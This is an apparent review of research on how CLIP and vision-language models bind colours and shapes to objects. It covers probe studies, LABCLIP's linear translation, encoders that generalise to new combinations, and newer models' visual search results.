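*TIE* (2026), one of the two recent correction methods, measured how well various signals inside CLIP's text encoder separate true attribute-object pairs in a caption from false ones. The similarity between the final token vectors did not separate them clearly. Attention in the first layer did, with an AUC of 0.980. (AUC is the probability that a random true pair scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.) But English adjectives usually stand next to their nouns. When *TIE* removed the effect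 of distance between tokens, the AUC fell to 0.648, so most of the signal reflects which words are close together.

Comparing text tokens with image patches, instead of one summary vector with another, doesn't solve the problem by itself. *ABE-CLIP* (2025), the other correction method, gives the example "A yellow cylinder and a red cube", in which the token for "red" can match the patches of the cylinder. It therefore moves each object's token vector closer to those of its own attributes before comparing the tokens with the patches.

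### What linear probes find in each encoder

Koishigarina and colleagues used linear probes to test the two encoders separately. Each scene in PUG:SPARE shows two of 12 animals in two of eight colours. CLIP chose the true caption exactly half the time, but the probes named the colour of a given animal with 95% accuracy from image vectors and 100% from caption vectors, whereas a pure bag of features would allow at most 50%.

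Smaller versions of CLIP gave similar results, with 90% and 92% for images and 99% for captions. For scenes like these, the image and caption vectors both keep the pairing, so the failure must come largely from how CLIP compares them.

A small example shows how both encoders can succeed while the comparison fails. Suppose the image encoder records the pairing in its fifth coordinate and the text encoder records it in its sixth:

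| | "Red square, blue circle" | "Blue square, red circle" |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 0) |
| Caption | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1) |

A linear probe can read the pairing perfectly from either the image vectors or the caption vectors. But every image vector has a dot product of 4 with every caption vector, so CLIP can do no better than chance at telling true captions from swapped ones. Moving the sixth number of each caption vector to the fifth place changes the dot product to 5 for true captions and 3 for swapped ones.

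The probes suggest that CLIP's image and text encoders store the pairing differently. A linear probe's weights show which direction in the embedding it uses, so the image and caption probes would have similar weights if both encoders stored the pairing in the same way. The cosine similarity between their weights was only 0.09 on PUG:SPARE and 0.20 on CLEVR, the dataset of coloured solids.

### Translating one code into the other

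Koishigarina and colleagues then tried to learn the translation. Their method, LABCLIP, freezes both encoders and trains a matrix *A* that multiplies every caption vector. The score for an image vector *i* and a caption vector *t* becomes *i*·*At* instead of *i*·*t*. They initialize *A* as the identity, which leaves the scores unchanged, and train it with the contrastive loss on batches that include swapped captions. For the largest CLIP model they used, *A* has about 590,000 parameters, compared with 428 million in the encoders.

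| | CLIP | LABCLIP | CLIP, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.58 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.53 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The table gives accuracy at choosing the true caption over the swapped one in held-out scenes. On PUG:SPARE, LABCLIP also found the true caption among all captions in the dataset 90% of the time, up from 6%. The similarity between the image and caption probes rose to 0.65.

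A linear map cannot add information about a particular image or caption, so the pairing must already be in both vectors. LABCLIP's result is stronger evidence than the probes alone, because LABCLIP uses the same kind of comparison as CLIP. The plausibility shortcut cannot explain the result on these datasets, since a caption that is wrong for one image is right for another.

The matrix may not have learned a general rule for pairing colours with objects. As with the probes, every coloured shape appears in training, so the matrix could learn a separate translation for each. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained it on an earlier two-object dataset by Lewis and colleagues, which withholds some coloured shapes from training, and its accuracy was 1.29%. When they redivided the same data so that every coloured shape appeared in training, accuracy rose to 94.3%. They argue that the original division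 tests generalisation to new combinations as well as binding, while theirs isolates binding. That distinction is reasonable, but it means the result supports only a translation for familiar pairings. Whether a single vector can bind unfamiliar ones depends on how the encoder builds the vector and on the encoder's training data.

### Gains and costs on real photographs

For photographs, Koishigarina and colleagues trained the matrix on captions from COCO or CC3M, a collection of web images, and added wrong captions made by shuffling nouns and adjectives. They also trained a version on COCO without wrong captions. All the models in the table use the same small version of CLIP.

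| | CLIP | NegCLIP | LABCLIP, COCO | LABCLIP, COCO, no wrong captions | LABCLIP, CC3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO attributes | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| ARO relations | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| ARO order, COCO | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| SugarCrepe add | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| SugarCrepe replace | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| SugarCrepe swap | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

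Koishigarina and colleagues attribute the gains to better binding, but part of them seems to have another source, because the version without wrong captions gains 7 of the 12 points on SugarCrepe swaps. Those 7 points may come from training on similar captions, since SugarCrepe uses COCO images. The wrong captions add the other 5 points on SugarCrepe swaps and 5 on ARO attributes, but 23 on ARO relations.

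The large gain on relations could come from the plausibility shortcut. In the COCO training, a shuffled caption is wrong for every image, so the matrix can lower the loss by giving shuffled captions low scores whatever the image. It can do this even though the score is computed from both the image and the caption. If every image vector is the sum of a shared part *m* and an individual part, the score contains the term *m*·*At*, which depends only on the caption. Scoring the benchmark captions against the average image vector would show how much of the gain this term explains.

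The version without wrong captions also supports the argument about batches. On CLEVR, it reached 0.95, the same as the version with swapped captions. CLEVR allows so few combinations of two objects that ordinary batches already contain many captions that differ only in which attribute goes with which object. On COCO, where such captions are rare, training with ordinary batches improved the ARO attribute score by just one point. The contrastive loss can evidently align pairings when batches contain many such captions.

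LABCLIP is worse than CLIP at classifying single objects by comparing an image with category names. With the matrix trained on COCO, accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.46 on ImageNet and from 0.65 to 0.57 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. With the matrix trained on CC3M, accuracy fell less, to 0.51 and 0.63. The image vectors don't change, so a probe trained on them classifies as well as before. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that training on binding makes the matrix less suited to distinguishing objects in general.

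### How much of the pairing comes from CLIP's training

The results for the encoders trained only to report colours complicate the claim that CLIP has learned to bind. These encoders never had to bind, but their probe scores of 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text exceed the 0.56 that a bag of features allows. CLIP scores 0.96 for images and 1.00 for text, so the colour-only encoders achieve a quarter of its gain over 0.56 for images and about two thirds for text.

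The high text score is therefore weak evidence about what CLIP learned. In a caption such as "blue cylinder and red cube", each colour is next to its object, and a transformer that mixes in any information about position may pass some of it on to the summary vector. This fits *TIE*'s finding about distance between tokens. Images have no such fixed format, and the gap between 0.66 and 0.96 suggests that CLIP's training contributed much more for images than for text.

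None of this weakens the diagnosis for two-object scenes. LABCLIP's success requires that the pairing be present in both vectors, whatever put it there.

### From two objects to crowded scenes

Linear probes recover binding information well from scenes with two objects, but Huang and colleagues' linear probe recovered almost none from scenes with 18. The difference comes more from what the summary vector contains than from the probes.

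Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's vector for a two-object scene is close to the sum of a vector for each object. Suppose the vector for a red cube is "red" plus "cube" plus a small part specific to red cubes. The sum for a red cube and a blue sphere then has the same colour and shape parts as the sum for a blue cube and a red sphere, but different specific parts. A linear probe can learn the directions of these specific parts and recover the pairing without multiplying any coordinates. This works for each coloured shape the probe has seen in training.

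The failure in crowded scenes probably occurs because the part of the vector specific to each object becomes too small to read. When 18 objects share a vector, each contributes less to it, and the other 17 add their own variation. A lack of directions cannot explain the failure, because Huang and colleagues used 64 coloured shapes and a vector with about a thousand coordinates has room for them all. Each colour in the crowded scenes also appears on three objects on average, as does each shape, so "What colour is the square?" has several answers, whereas in the two-object scenes it has one.

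The two experiments also used different encoders, since Huang and colleagues ran their 18-object test on DINOv2. But accuracy declines within CLIP too. Koishigarina and colleagues increased the number of objects from two to ten and counted an answer as correct only if the probe named every colour of the given shape. Image accuracy fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6, while text accuracy stayed above 0.8. Huang and colleagues found that the share of binding information they could recover from CLIP's image vectors fell as they increased the number of colours and shapes from one to seven each. So the image vector appears to keep the pairing in simple scenes and gradually lose it, or make it harder to read, as scenes become more complex.

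In a test called conjunctive search, probes could still detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes with 35 objects in view, although CLIP's own comparison with captions stayed at chance. This does not necessarily conflict with the decline described above, because the probe's task is easier in conjunctive search, where the target is always a red sphere and there are only two other kinds of object.

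Even a bag of features could solve this test if it records amounts. Without the red sphere, the red things are exactly the cubes, so there are equal numbers of each. With it, there is one more red thing than there are cubes. A linear probe can subtract one amount from the other without any information about which object has which feature. For this to work with 35 objects, an encoder would need to represent amounts accurately, and objects of different sizes would make that harder. But unlike the swap test, this test doesn't rule out that strategy, so it is weaker evidence of binding than the two-object probes.

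### Spatial relations are a separate problem

Pairing a colour with an object does not involve a relation between objects, so Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether better attribute binding also improves performance on spatial relations.

LABCLIP trained on COCO did no better than CLIP on What'sUp, where both scored 31%, and barely better on COCO-Spatial, where it scored 48% and CLIP scored 47%. Yet the same LABCLIP matrix had raised the ARO relation score from 63% to 82%, and many ARO relations are spatial. If the matrix had learned to match relations between image and text, some of that gain should have appeared on What'sUp and COCO-Spatial too. This strengthens the suspicion that much of the ARO gain came from recognising odd captions.

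Koishigarina and colleagues then trained the matrix on half of each spatial dataset, with wrong spatial captions as negatives, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy rose to 54% on What'sUp, 64% on COCO-Spatial and 55% on GQA-Spatial. Both vectors therefore contain some spatial information, but the translation recovers much less of it than it does for colours. The small size of What'sUp may be part of the reason, since training a matrix with hundreds of thousands of numbers takes many examples.

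The vectors may also contain less to recover, since CLIP's patch tokens came last among the four encoders compared in the earlier direction tests, before any pooling. CLIP's image encoder may therefore be losing information about relations between objects, which no adjustment to the text side could restore.

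## Can a single image or text vector bind combinations it has not seen?

Koishigarina and colleagues used a matrix to translate CLIP's caption vectors, which worked for familiar coloured shapes but failed on new ones. A person who knows "red" and "cube" can recognise a red cube without having seen one. An encoder can do this with a single vector only if it builds the vector by a rule that extends to new combinations. Most of the evidence concerns summary vectors and attribute binding, and little of it covers relations.

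### New combinations of colour and shape

In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2024) split the 24 combinations of eight colours and three shapes into 14 for training, two for validation and eight for testing. The training set included every colour and every shape but left out some combinations, such as red cubes. The model chose among five labels for each picture.

Without further training, CLIP chose the correct label for 92.4% of the test set when the picture showed one object, but for 31.4% when it showed two. In the two-object task, the correct label describes one of the objects, such as "red cube" for a red cube and a yellow sphere, and the wrong labels include "red sphere" and "yellow cube". A bag of features cannot separate the correct label from these two, but it can usually reject the other two labels, so it would score about 33%. CLIP scored close to this,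 and only 1.5% of its errors had both the colour and the shape wrong.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the training combinations to 86.9% but lowered it on new ones to 0.25%, far below the 20% expected from random guessing. The model must have favored labels it had seen in training. For example, when a picture showed a red cube and a grey cylinder, both swapped labels ("red cylinder" and "grey cube") had appeared in training.

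Lewis and colleagues also replaced CLIP's text encoder with models that build a label's vector by an explicit rule, and trained these models to match CLIP's frozen image vectors. Adding a colour vector to a shape vector scored 21.4% on new two-object scenes. No image encoder could have made this rule work. If every label vector is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, the scores for "red cube" and "yellow sphere" have the same total as those for "red sphere" and "yellow cube". For a scene with a red cube and a yellow sphere, the two correct labels therefore cannot both score higher than the two swapped ones, apart from small effects of vector length.

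A role-filler model did no better (20.4%). It uses Plate's circular convolution to bind the colour to a colour role and the shape to a shape role, then adds the results, so it is additive too. Rules that multiply colour and shape can give each combination its own vector, but they scored below 1% on new two-object scenes. They also did badly on new single objects, where binding isn't needed, so they may simply have overfitted.

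In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues (2025) added cones to the benchmark and compared CLIP with ViLT, which processes image and text tokens together in one transformer. After fine-tuning, CLIP scored 23.4% on new two-object combinations and ViLT scored 83.5%. CLIP did better on new single objects, scoring 91.2% to ViLT's 77.2%, so ViLT's advantage on combinations did not come from recognising colours and shapes better. CLIP's difficulty is therefore probably due in part to compressing the image and the text into separate vectors before comparing them. On the relations "left" and "right", all the models did poorly when the options included familiar labels. Pearson and colleagues suggest that CLIP's vectors for the two relations may be too similar.

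### An argument that no suitable space exists

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that these failures follow from CLIP's geometry. They set four conditions for an ideal space like CLIP's, in which every vector has length one:

- Categories: an image is closer to the names of objects it shows than to the names of others. Changing an object's colour or location changes its vector less than changing the object does.
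- Attribute binding: an image of a red car is closer to the text "red" than an image of a black car is. Images with swapped attributes have different vectors.
- Spatial relations: images with different locations or relations have different vectors, and images that share a relation are closer than images that don't.
- Negation: a text is less similar to its own negation than any other text is, and "not a car" and "not a ball" are more similar to each other than "car" and "ball" are.

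According to the abstract, no space can satisfy any two of these conditions together. The paper's proofs show only that a space satisfying the first condition cannot satisfy any of the others.

Kang and colleagues' argument about binding has three steps. First, they define the best vector for an image of a car and a ball as the one that maximizes total similarity to the vectors for a car alone and a ball alone, minus similarity to the vectors for all other objects. If the vectors for all objects roughly cancel when added up, this best vector is the sum of the car and ball vectors, scaled to length one.

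Second, they treat an attribute as a small shift. The first condition requires a red car to stay close to a car in general, and the second requires it to move towards the text "red". They assume the shift points exactly in the direction of "red". The shift is then the same for objects equally related to the colour, such as a car and a ball.

Third, they add the object vectors. Let car be (1, 0, 0, 0) and ball be (0, 1, 0, 0), and let red and black add 0.3 to the third and fourth coordinates, respectively. "Red car, black ball" and "black car, red ball" both sum to (1, 1, 0.3, 0.3) before scaling, so their final vectors are identical, which violates the second condition.

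The assumption in the second step is the weak point. The conditions require a red car to move towards "red", but they allow it to move in another direction too. Suppose a red car and a black ball each also have 0.05 in a fifth coordinate, while a black car and a red ball have −0.05. The two sums are now (1, 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) and (1, 1, 0.3, 0.3, −0.1). Each scene is still the sum of its objects, and the vectors meet every requirement of the first two conditions that applies to these scenes. The two sums have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but a caption with the same vector as its image would still match that image best.

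Kang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. In a simulation, they add random noise to the shifts, and the swapped scenes keep a similarity of about 1. But their condition only requires a similarity below 1, and a trained encoder can separate the scenes better than random noise does by adding the same small vector whenever a red car appears.

For spatial relations, the paper considers three images, where the first shares a location with the second and a relation with the third, and derives that the first cannot be close to both in the required way. For negation, it derives that "not a car" must have the opposite vector to "car". Two negated texts would then be exactly as similar to each other as the original texts are, when they should be more similar. The objection to the binding proof doesn't settle whether either of these results holds.

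They conclude that retraining or reprojecting CLIP's vectors cannot fix the problem, and propose comparing every text token with every image patch. A small convolutional network scores the table of similarities. It also receives fixed rows of numbers for words such as "left of", whose token vectors carry little visual information. Trained on about 20,000 examples, this method raised accuracy on What'sUp, the test of object positions, from 30.5% to 63.7%. A small network given only the two summary vectors performed no better than chance.

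This is good evidence that spatial information is easier to extract from the tokens than from the summaries, but a failure to learn from 20,000 examples doesn't prove that the summaries lack it. For attributes, Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix succeeded on familiar combinations, which conflicts with the claim about reprojection.

### Scene vectors as sums of object vectors

Uselis and colleagues tested how well CLIP's vector for a scene with two objects matches the sum of a vector for each object. They estimated the vector for a red cube, for example, by averaging the vectors of all scenes that contain one. For comparison, they also added up vectors for the separate features, as a bag of features would. The table gives the share of the variation between scenes that each sum explains, using separate estimates for an object's first and second position.

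| | CLIP, text | Untrained, text | CLIP, images | Untrained, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of object vectors | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Sum of feature vectors | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.34 |

A bag of features thus explains most of the variation in CLIP's vectors. Object vectors explain a further 8 percentage points for text and 13 for images, so the vectors may contain the combination-specific part that the impossibility argument assumes doesn't exist. This difference is just as large in the untrained encoders, so it doesn't show that training created such a part. Training did make the sums much more precise. The image vector in the set closest to the sum belonged to the right scene 93% of the time for CLIP and 25% of the time for the untrained encoder.

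In the editing test, Uselis and colleagues subtracted one object's vector from a scene's vector and added another's, for example to replace a red cube with a blue one. With CLIP and rendered solids, the real scene closest to the edited vector was the intended one nearly 100% of the time. Object vectors estimated from pictures of single objects worked almost as well, at 97%. They report no editing results for untrained encoders.

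These figures are for scenes whose two objects share no feature. When the objects shared a colour or shape, as with a red cube and a red sphere, success fell to 38%, and to 8% with vectors from single-object pictures. The simple sum therefore works poorly in the scenes where features are most easily confused. It works better with more objects and more realistic pictures. For three solids, object vectors explained 72% of the variation and feature vectors 67%. In a set of 625 generated product photographs, such as a striped mug next to a floral vase, edits led to the intended scene 68% of the time.

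In the removal test, subtracting the right objects' vectors left a new probe unable to name the objects. A similar test subtracted the colour and animal vectors from CLIP's image vectors. Accuracy at naming features fell from 0.94 to 0.05, but accuracy at naming whole objects fell only from 0.96 to 0.85. The remaining part, which is specific to each combination, is therefore enough for a probe to identify most objects. The result was similar for the untrained image encoder, where object accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

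A fixed random pairing weakens the control with mismatched objects. The control subtracts another object's vector in place of each object's own, and since that other object is always the same, the subtraction reveals the original object. In the untrained text encoder, subtracting mismatched objects raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.93. Drawing new mismatched objects for every scene would avoid this problem.

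### Looking for a rule behind the object vectors

If the image and text encoders stored a separate, arbitrary vector for each combination, nothing would determine their vectors for a new combination or make those vectors match.

If a simple rule produces CLIP's scene vectors, a network should be able to learn it from some combinations of colour and shape and apply it to others. Uselis and colleagues tested this by training small networks to predict the vectors from a list of the colours and shapes in each scene. The networks had one hidden layer of 64 to 4,096 units and were trained on 10% to 90% of the possible objects. The test scenes contained only the remaining objects. The researchers then applied probes trained on real scene vectors to the predicted ones. They call an encoder's mapping complex when the networks fail to generalise to the new objects.

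The predicted vectors usually contained the right features but rarely the right combinations. Feature accuracy was over 80% once the network had seen more than 30% of the objects. Object accuracy never exceeded 20% for image encoders, including DINOv2, at any network size or share of training objects. The best result for CLIP's text encoder was 21%. Two methods based on decision trees did no better.

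The measure depends on the model that does the predicting, as the paper acknowledges. The rendered solids also come in only 24 combinations and the coloured animals in 96, which may be too few for a network to infer a rule. The encoders described next did follow a learnable rule, but they had at least 400 possible objects. A fairer comparison would test CLIP on pictures with a similar number of combinations.

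### Encoders that bind new combinations

Uselis and colleagues then trained pairs of encoders from scratch to test whether any network of this type can generalise. Each encoder is a transformer with about 20 million parameters that outputs a single vector of 512 numbers. In each pair, one encodes a scene of one or two objects and the other encodes a query, either a feature or a complete object. Training is contrastive, as for CLIP, but the mismatched queries include objects with swapped features.

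An object has two or more features, each with up to 50 possible values. The researchers withheld some of the possible objects and tested the encoders on scenes containing only withheld objects. The encoders had to score the objects in the scene higher than objects formed by swapping their features.

With 400 possible objects, accuracy was high only after the encoders had seen about half of them. With 2,500 or more, seeing about 30% was generally enough. In the largest set, of 125,000 objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training increased from 30% to 40%. These objects can form about 15 billion two-object scenes, too many for the encoders to have memorised. Recognising single features on unseen objects required far fewer training objects.

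The small networks that had failed to predict CLIP's vectors could predict those of the successful encoders, even for unseen objects. Uselis and colleagues then compared three formulas for the vector of a scene. The first object has colour *c*₁ and shape *s*₁, and the second has colour *c*₂ and shape *s*₂. Each *u* and *v* is a learned vector, and two vectors are multiplied coordinate by coordinate.

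| Formula | Vector of the scene |
|---|---|
| Additive | *u*(*c*₁) + *u*(*s*₁) + *u*(*c*₂) + *u*(*s*₂) |
| Per-object products | additive part + *v*₁(*c*₁)*v*₁(*s*₁) + *v*₂(*c*₂)*v*₂(*s*₂) |
| Global product | additive part + *v*₁(*c*₁)*v*₁(*s*₁)*v*₂(*c*₂)*v*₂(*s*₂) |

The additive formula is a bag of features, so it does not record which color goes with which shape. Multiplying the vectors element by element adds that pairing. This example ignores the two positions for now and uses the *v* vectors (1, 2) for red, (2, 1) for blue, (1, 3) for square and (3, 1) for circle. A red square contributes (1, 6) and a blue circle (6, 1), which add up to (7, 7). A blue square contributes (2, 3) and a red circle (3, 2), which add up to (5, 5), so the two scenes get different vectors. The rule also works for new combinations, because an encoder can learn the vector for red from red circles and the vector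 for square from blue squares. It resembles Smolensky's tensor product but keeps only the diagonal of his table.

The global product needs the separate vectors for first and second position. Without them, it would multiply the same four vectors for both scenes and get the same result.

Both product formulas captured which features belong together in unseen objects, but the additive formula did not. The global product did best, especially when there were many possible objects. Across about 500 trained models, those that generalised better also fitted the global product better, though this correlation doesn't prove that the encoders compute such a product internally. The global product multiplies features of both objects together, so its scene vectors are not simply sums of object vectors like those in CLIP.

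For CLIP and DINOv2, the same formula predicted the features but almost none of the combinations. Huang and colleagues' product-based probe succeeded on DINOv2, but it was trained on every combination, so the two results are consistent.

### What this means for the impossibility claim

Uselis and colleagues' encoders use the same kind of space that Kang and colleagues describe, yet they recognise both features and new combinations. This contradicts the claim that such a space cannot both handle basic content and bind attributes. One working example, even on synthetic data, is enough to refute a claim that none can exist. However, Uselis and colleagues didn't test every inequality in the first condition, so the example is not exact. They also didn't test spatial relations or negation, so those parts of the claim remain open.

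The use of synthetic data matters more for the question of whether an encoder trained on photographs would learn such a rule. In the main experiments, the "vision" encoder received a sequence of tokens instead of images. The sequence listed each object's features between a start marker and an end marker, so the encoder never had to work out which features belonged to the same object. It only had to preserve these groups in one vector.

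Uselis and colleagues repeated the experiments with images. Each object was a coloured square with a coloured border, and each colour had 50 possible values. The main results held when the images were noisy and the squares overlapped. This shows that a network can learn the rule from images, though coloured squares are far easier to separate than objects in a street scene.

### What captions teach an encoder

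If the architecture allows binding, CLIP's training data may explain why it doesn't learn to match new combinations. A lack of variety in the captions is unlikely to explain this alone, because 400 million captions probably include many combinations of common colours and objects. The captions may instead make binding unnecessary, as in the earlier argument about training batches.

Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, tested this by training small versions of CLIP from scratch on pictures of handwritten digits that vary in colour, size, rotation and three kinds of distortion. They varied four properties of the data: how often an image shows two objects, how often the caption mentions both, how many attributes the caption gives for each object, and how often one object is salient, meaning that it is in the centre of the image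 and mentioned first in the caption. To choose realistic values, they labelled 100 images from CC12M, a collection of web images with captions.

The table shows how often each model chooses the true caption over one with an attribute swapped. Chance is 50%, and the test includes only cases where the model recognises the attribute on both objects. In the "ideal" data, the images always show two objects and the captions always mention both, no object is salient, and each object has 3.5 attributes on average. The larger models use bigger embeddings and training batches.

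| Data and model | Colour | Size | Fracture | Rotation | Swelling | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, small | 50.5% | 54.5% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 53.3% | 50.1% |
| Realistic, larger | 54.7% | 65.5% | 50.1% | 74.0% | 54.6% | 55.4% |
| Realistic, small, with swapped captions | 77.1% | 75.7% | 54.8% | 74.8% | 56.4% | 62.4% |
| Ideal, small | 94.7% | 91.3% | 61.9% | 92.4% | 66.4% | 90.0% |
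| Ideal, larger | 100.0% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.4% |

Changing the data helped far more than enlarging the model and batches or adding swapped captions as NegCLIP does. Gurung and colleagues conclude that bigger batches do not solve the problem. But the rise from 50.9% to 74.0% on rotation suggests that scale helps somewhat. Their batches also had at most 256 pairs, while the original CLIP used 32,768.

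Binding improved as more images showed two objects and more captions mentioned both, although the effect of the captions was weaker in larger models. Binding was best when captions mentioned an intermediate number of attributes. The encoder can ignore how attributes are paired when captions mention few of them, because such captions seldom differ only in the pairing, and when captions mention many, because the list of attributes alone is usually enough to identify the image.

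Salient objects harmed binding the most. If captions mostly describe the central object, an encoder can match them by representing that object's features and largely ignoring the rest. Binding accuracy was very low when more than three quarters of the images had a salient object, and Gurung and colleagues found at least one in over 90% of their web images. When salient objects were that common, changing the other properties made less difference. The same trends appeared for combinations of digits and attributes that they had withheld from training, such as red threes.

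Real captions are less regular than this. People don't always name the central object first, and they sometimes choose words to distinguish similar objects. Gurung and colleagues could not repeat the experiment on web data because labelling these properties for enough images would cost too much. They propose rewriting some web captions to leave out the salient object, so that an encoder has to represent the other objects too.

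## Do vision-language models use the bindings their image encoder supplies?

CLIP compares an image with a caption using one summary vector for each. A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes an answer. Usually, an image encoder produces patch tokens, a connector maps them into the space of the language model's word vectors, and the language model processes them together with the prompt. The language model's self-attention can use individual patch tokens instead of a single summary vector. The tests on DINOv2 showed that patch tokens can preserve nearly all the attribute bindings in a crowded scene, so such a model could in principle name every object's colour correctly.

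A vision-language model also has to read the right patches, and similar objects can draw attention away from them even when every token binds colour and shape perfectly. Suppose the target is a red square, each object has one token, and a token scores 3 for each feature it shares with the target. The red square scores 6, while distractors that are red circles or blue squares score 3. After a softmax, the target gets 83% of the attention with four of these distractors but only 29% with 49. If the 49 distractors were blue circles, which score 0, the target would get 89%.

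### Errors grow when objects share features

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, found this pattern in GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. In the easy version of their search task, the models looked for a green circle among red ones, and all had perfect accuracy with up to 50 distractors. In the hard version, they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added.

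The models counted well up to about five objects, but accuracy dropped sharply from six onwards. It was lowest when all the objects had the same colour and shape, and highest when they all differed. This suggests that similar objects interfere with each other. In a picture of identical red circles, for example, the difficulty is telling the circles apart, not pairing attributes correctly, since there is no other colour or shape to mix in.

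The description task tests attribute binding more directly. The models listed the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues counted "feature triplets", sets of three objects such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which could lead a model to report a yellow X. Errors increased with the number of triplets as well as the number of objects. They measured errors by the number of changes needed to correct the description, so the count also included missed objects and misnamed shapes.

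Campbell and colleagues compare these errors with human vision under time pressure. People who cannot attend to objects one by one can reliably judge only about four to six of them, and they sometimes see illusory conjunctions. But the comparison is loose, because the search and counting prompts included an instruction to describe each object before answering. The models therefore had a chance to go through the objects in turn, which people cannot do in a brief glimpse.

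### Newer models on visual search

These scores are now out of date for search. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters in the picture, GPT-4o scored 50%, which is chance, and o4-mini scored 54%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% when it had to answer at once and 98% when it could reason first. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also scored 98%. Each score comes from only 50 pictures, but the gap between the older and newer models is too large to be sampling error. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) also found that GPT-4o did worse on similar tasks as the number of distractors increased.

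The newer models succeed in different ways. When the target was present, GPT-5.5 wrote about five more reasoning tokens for each additional letter, much as people take longer when there are more items to check. Claude Opus 4.8 typically used only about five tokens in total, so a long written search isn't necessary for success. For people, each additional item adds more time when the target is absent than when it is present. The models' reasoning tokens showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that the models don't check items one by one as people do.

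Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also found a black T among black Ls, which requires telling apart two arrangements of the same strokes. In pictures of up to 32 letters, Opus 4.8 counted one to four Ts with 97% accuracy and GPT-5.5 with 99%. But even the 2024 models could count up to four objects, and Wick did not test larger counts or full descriptions of crowded scenes. The results therefore show that search has improved greatly, but not that binding errors have disappeared.

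### Raven matrices, one cell at a time

In *How Far Are We from Intelligent Visual Deductive Reasoning?*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found similar mixing in another task, solving Raven matrices. A Raven matrix is a grid of figures with one missing, and the solver has to infer the rule and choose the missing figure. On the RAVEN collection of these puzzles, GPT-4V scored 12%, no better than guessing, while people score about 85%.

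When the researchers asked GPT-4V to describe the cells, it sometimes combined elements of neighbouring figures, producing what they call "Chimera descriptions". When they supplied each cell as a separate image along with the full puzzle, the descriptions became more accurate and the score on 60 RAVEN puzzles rose from 7.4% to 21.2%. *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023) had already noted that splitting up a Raven puzzle made GPT-4V's answers more reliable.

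Campbell and colleagues found a similar benefit in a task of choosing which of two pairs of objects shows the same relations as a third pair. When each pair was shown in its own image, GPT-4V's accuracy at naming all the objects' features rose from 85% to 100%.

Splitting an image helps the encoder, which no longer processes neighbouring figures together, and the language model, which receives clear boundaries between them. Each figure may also get more patches. The improvement therefore suggests that interference between figures causes errors, but doesn't show where the interference occurs.

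GPT-4V had other problems besides mixing. After it wrongly described a row of dots as a vertical line, it repeated the mistake for later cells. Zhang and colleagues also gave it correct written descriptions of three puzzles they had made. Over ten runs per puzzle, accuracy rose from 20% to 80% on the medium puzzle but only from 20% to 40% on the hard one, so GPT-4V also had trouble with the reasoning.

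### An index for each object

To find out how such models retrieve bindings, researchers need access to their internal vectors. Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, studied seven open models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. The models had to complete prompts such as "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a", where the missing object might be a green triangle. They appear to do this in three steps:

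1. At the words "red square", the model finds the matching patches and retrieves an index of the object's location.
2. At the end of the prompt, it selects the index of an object that the prompt hasn't mentioned.
3. It uses that index to attend to the object's patches and retrieve their colour and shape.

Assouel and colleagues call these indices position IDs. They resemble labels that earlier work had found in text-only language models, but they refer to places in the image. In the Qwen models, the IDs mainly encode an object's position relative to the other objects, not its absolute position in the image. The difference is less clear in the LLaVA models.

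In one experiment, the researchers separated location from content by swapping the positions of two triangles. The first picture has an orange triangle on the left and a purple one on the right, and the second has them the other way round. The correct next word after "There is an orange triangle and a" is "purple" for both pictures, even though the purple triangle has moved.

The researchers copied the output of individual attention heads, which are separate attention operations within a layer, from the second run into the first. If a head carries the target's colour, the answer should not change, because the target is purple in both runs. If it carries the location, the model should use the colour on the left of the first picture and answer "orange". In Qwen2-VL, copying certain heads in layers 18 and 19 shifted the answer towards "orange". Similar tests located the first step mainly in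 layers 12 to 16 and the third in layers 20 to 27.

Assouel and colleagues then edited the indices directly. In realistic rendered scenes with two coloured animals, they subtracted one index's average vector and added the other's. With all seven models and all three kinds of head, this made the model describe the other animal in more than 79% of cases. They report the best result from a range of settings, so the figure may be somewhat high.

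They also swapped two objects' indices within the keys of their patches, which led the models to report the wrong object's colour. In an earlier version of the paper, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) report that this swap succeeded 93% to 99% of the time in the later layers of Qwen2-VL, and much less often in earlier layers. These interventions are stronger evidence than a probe because they change the model's answers in a predicted way.

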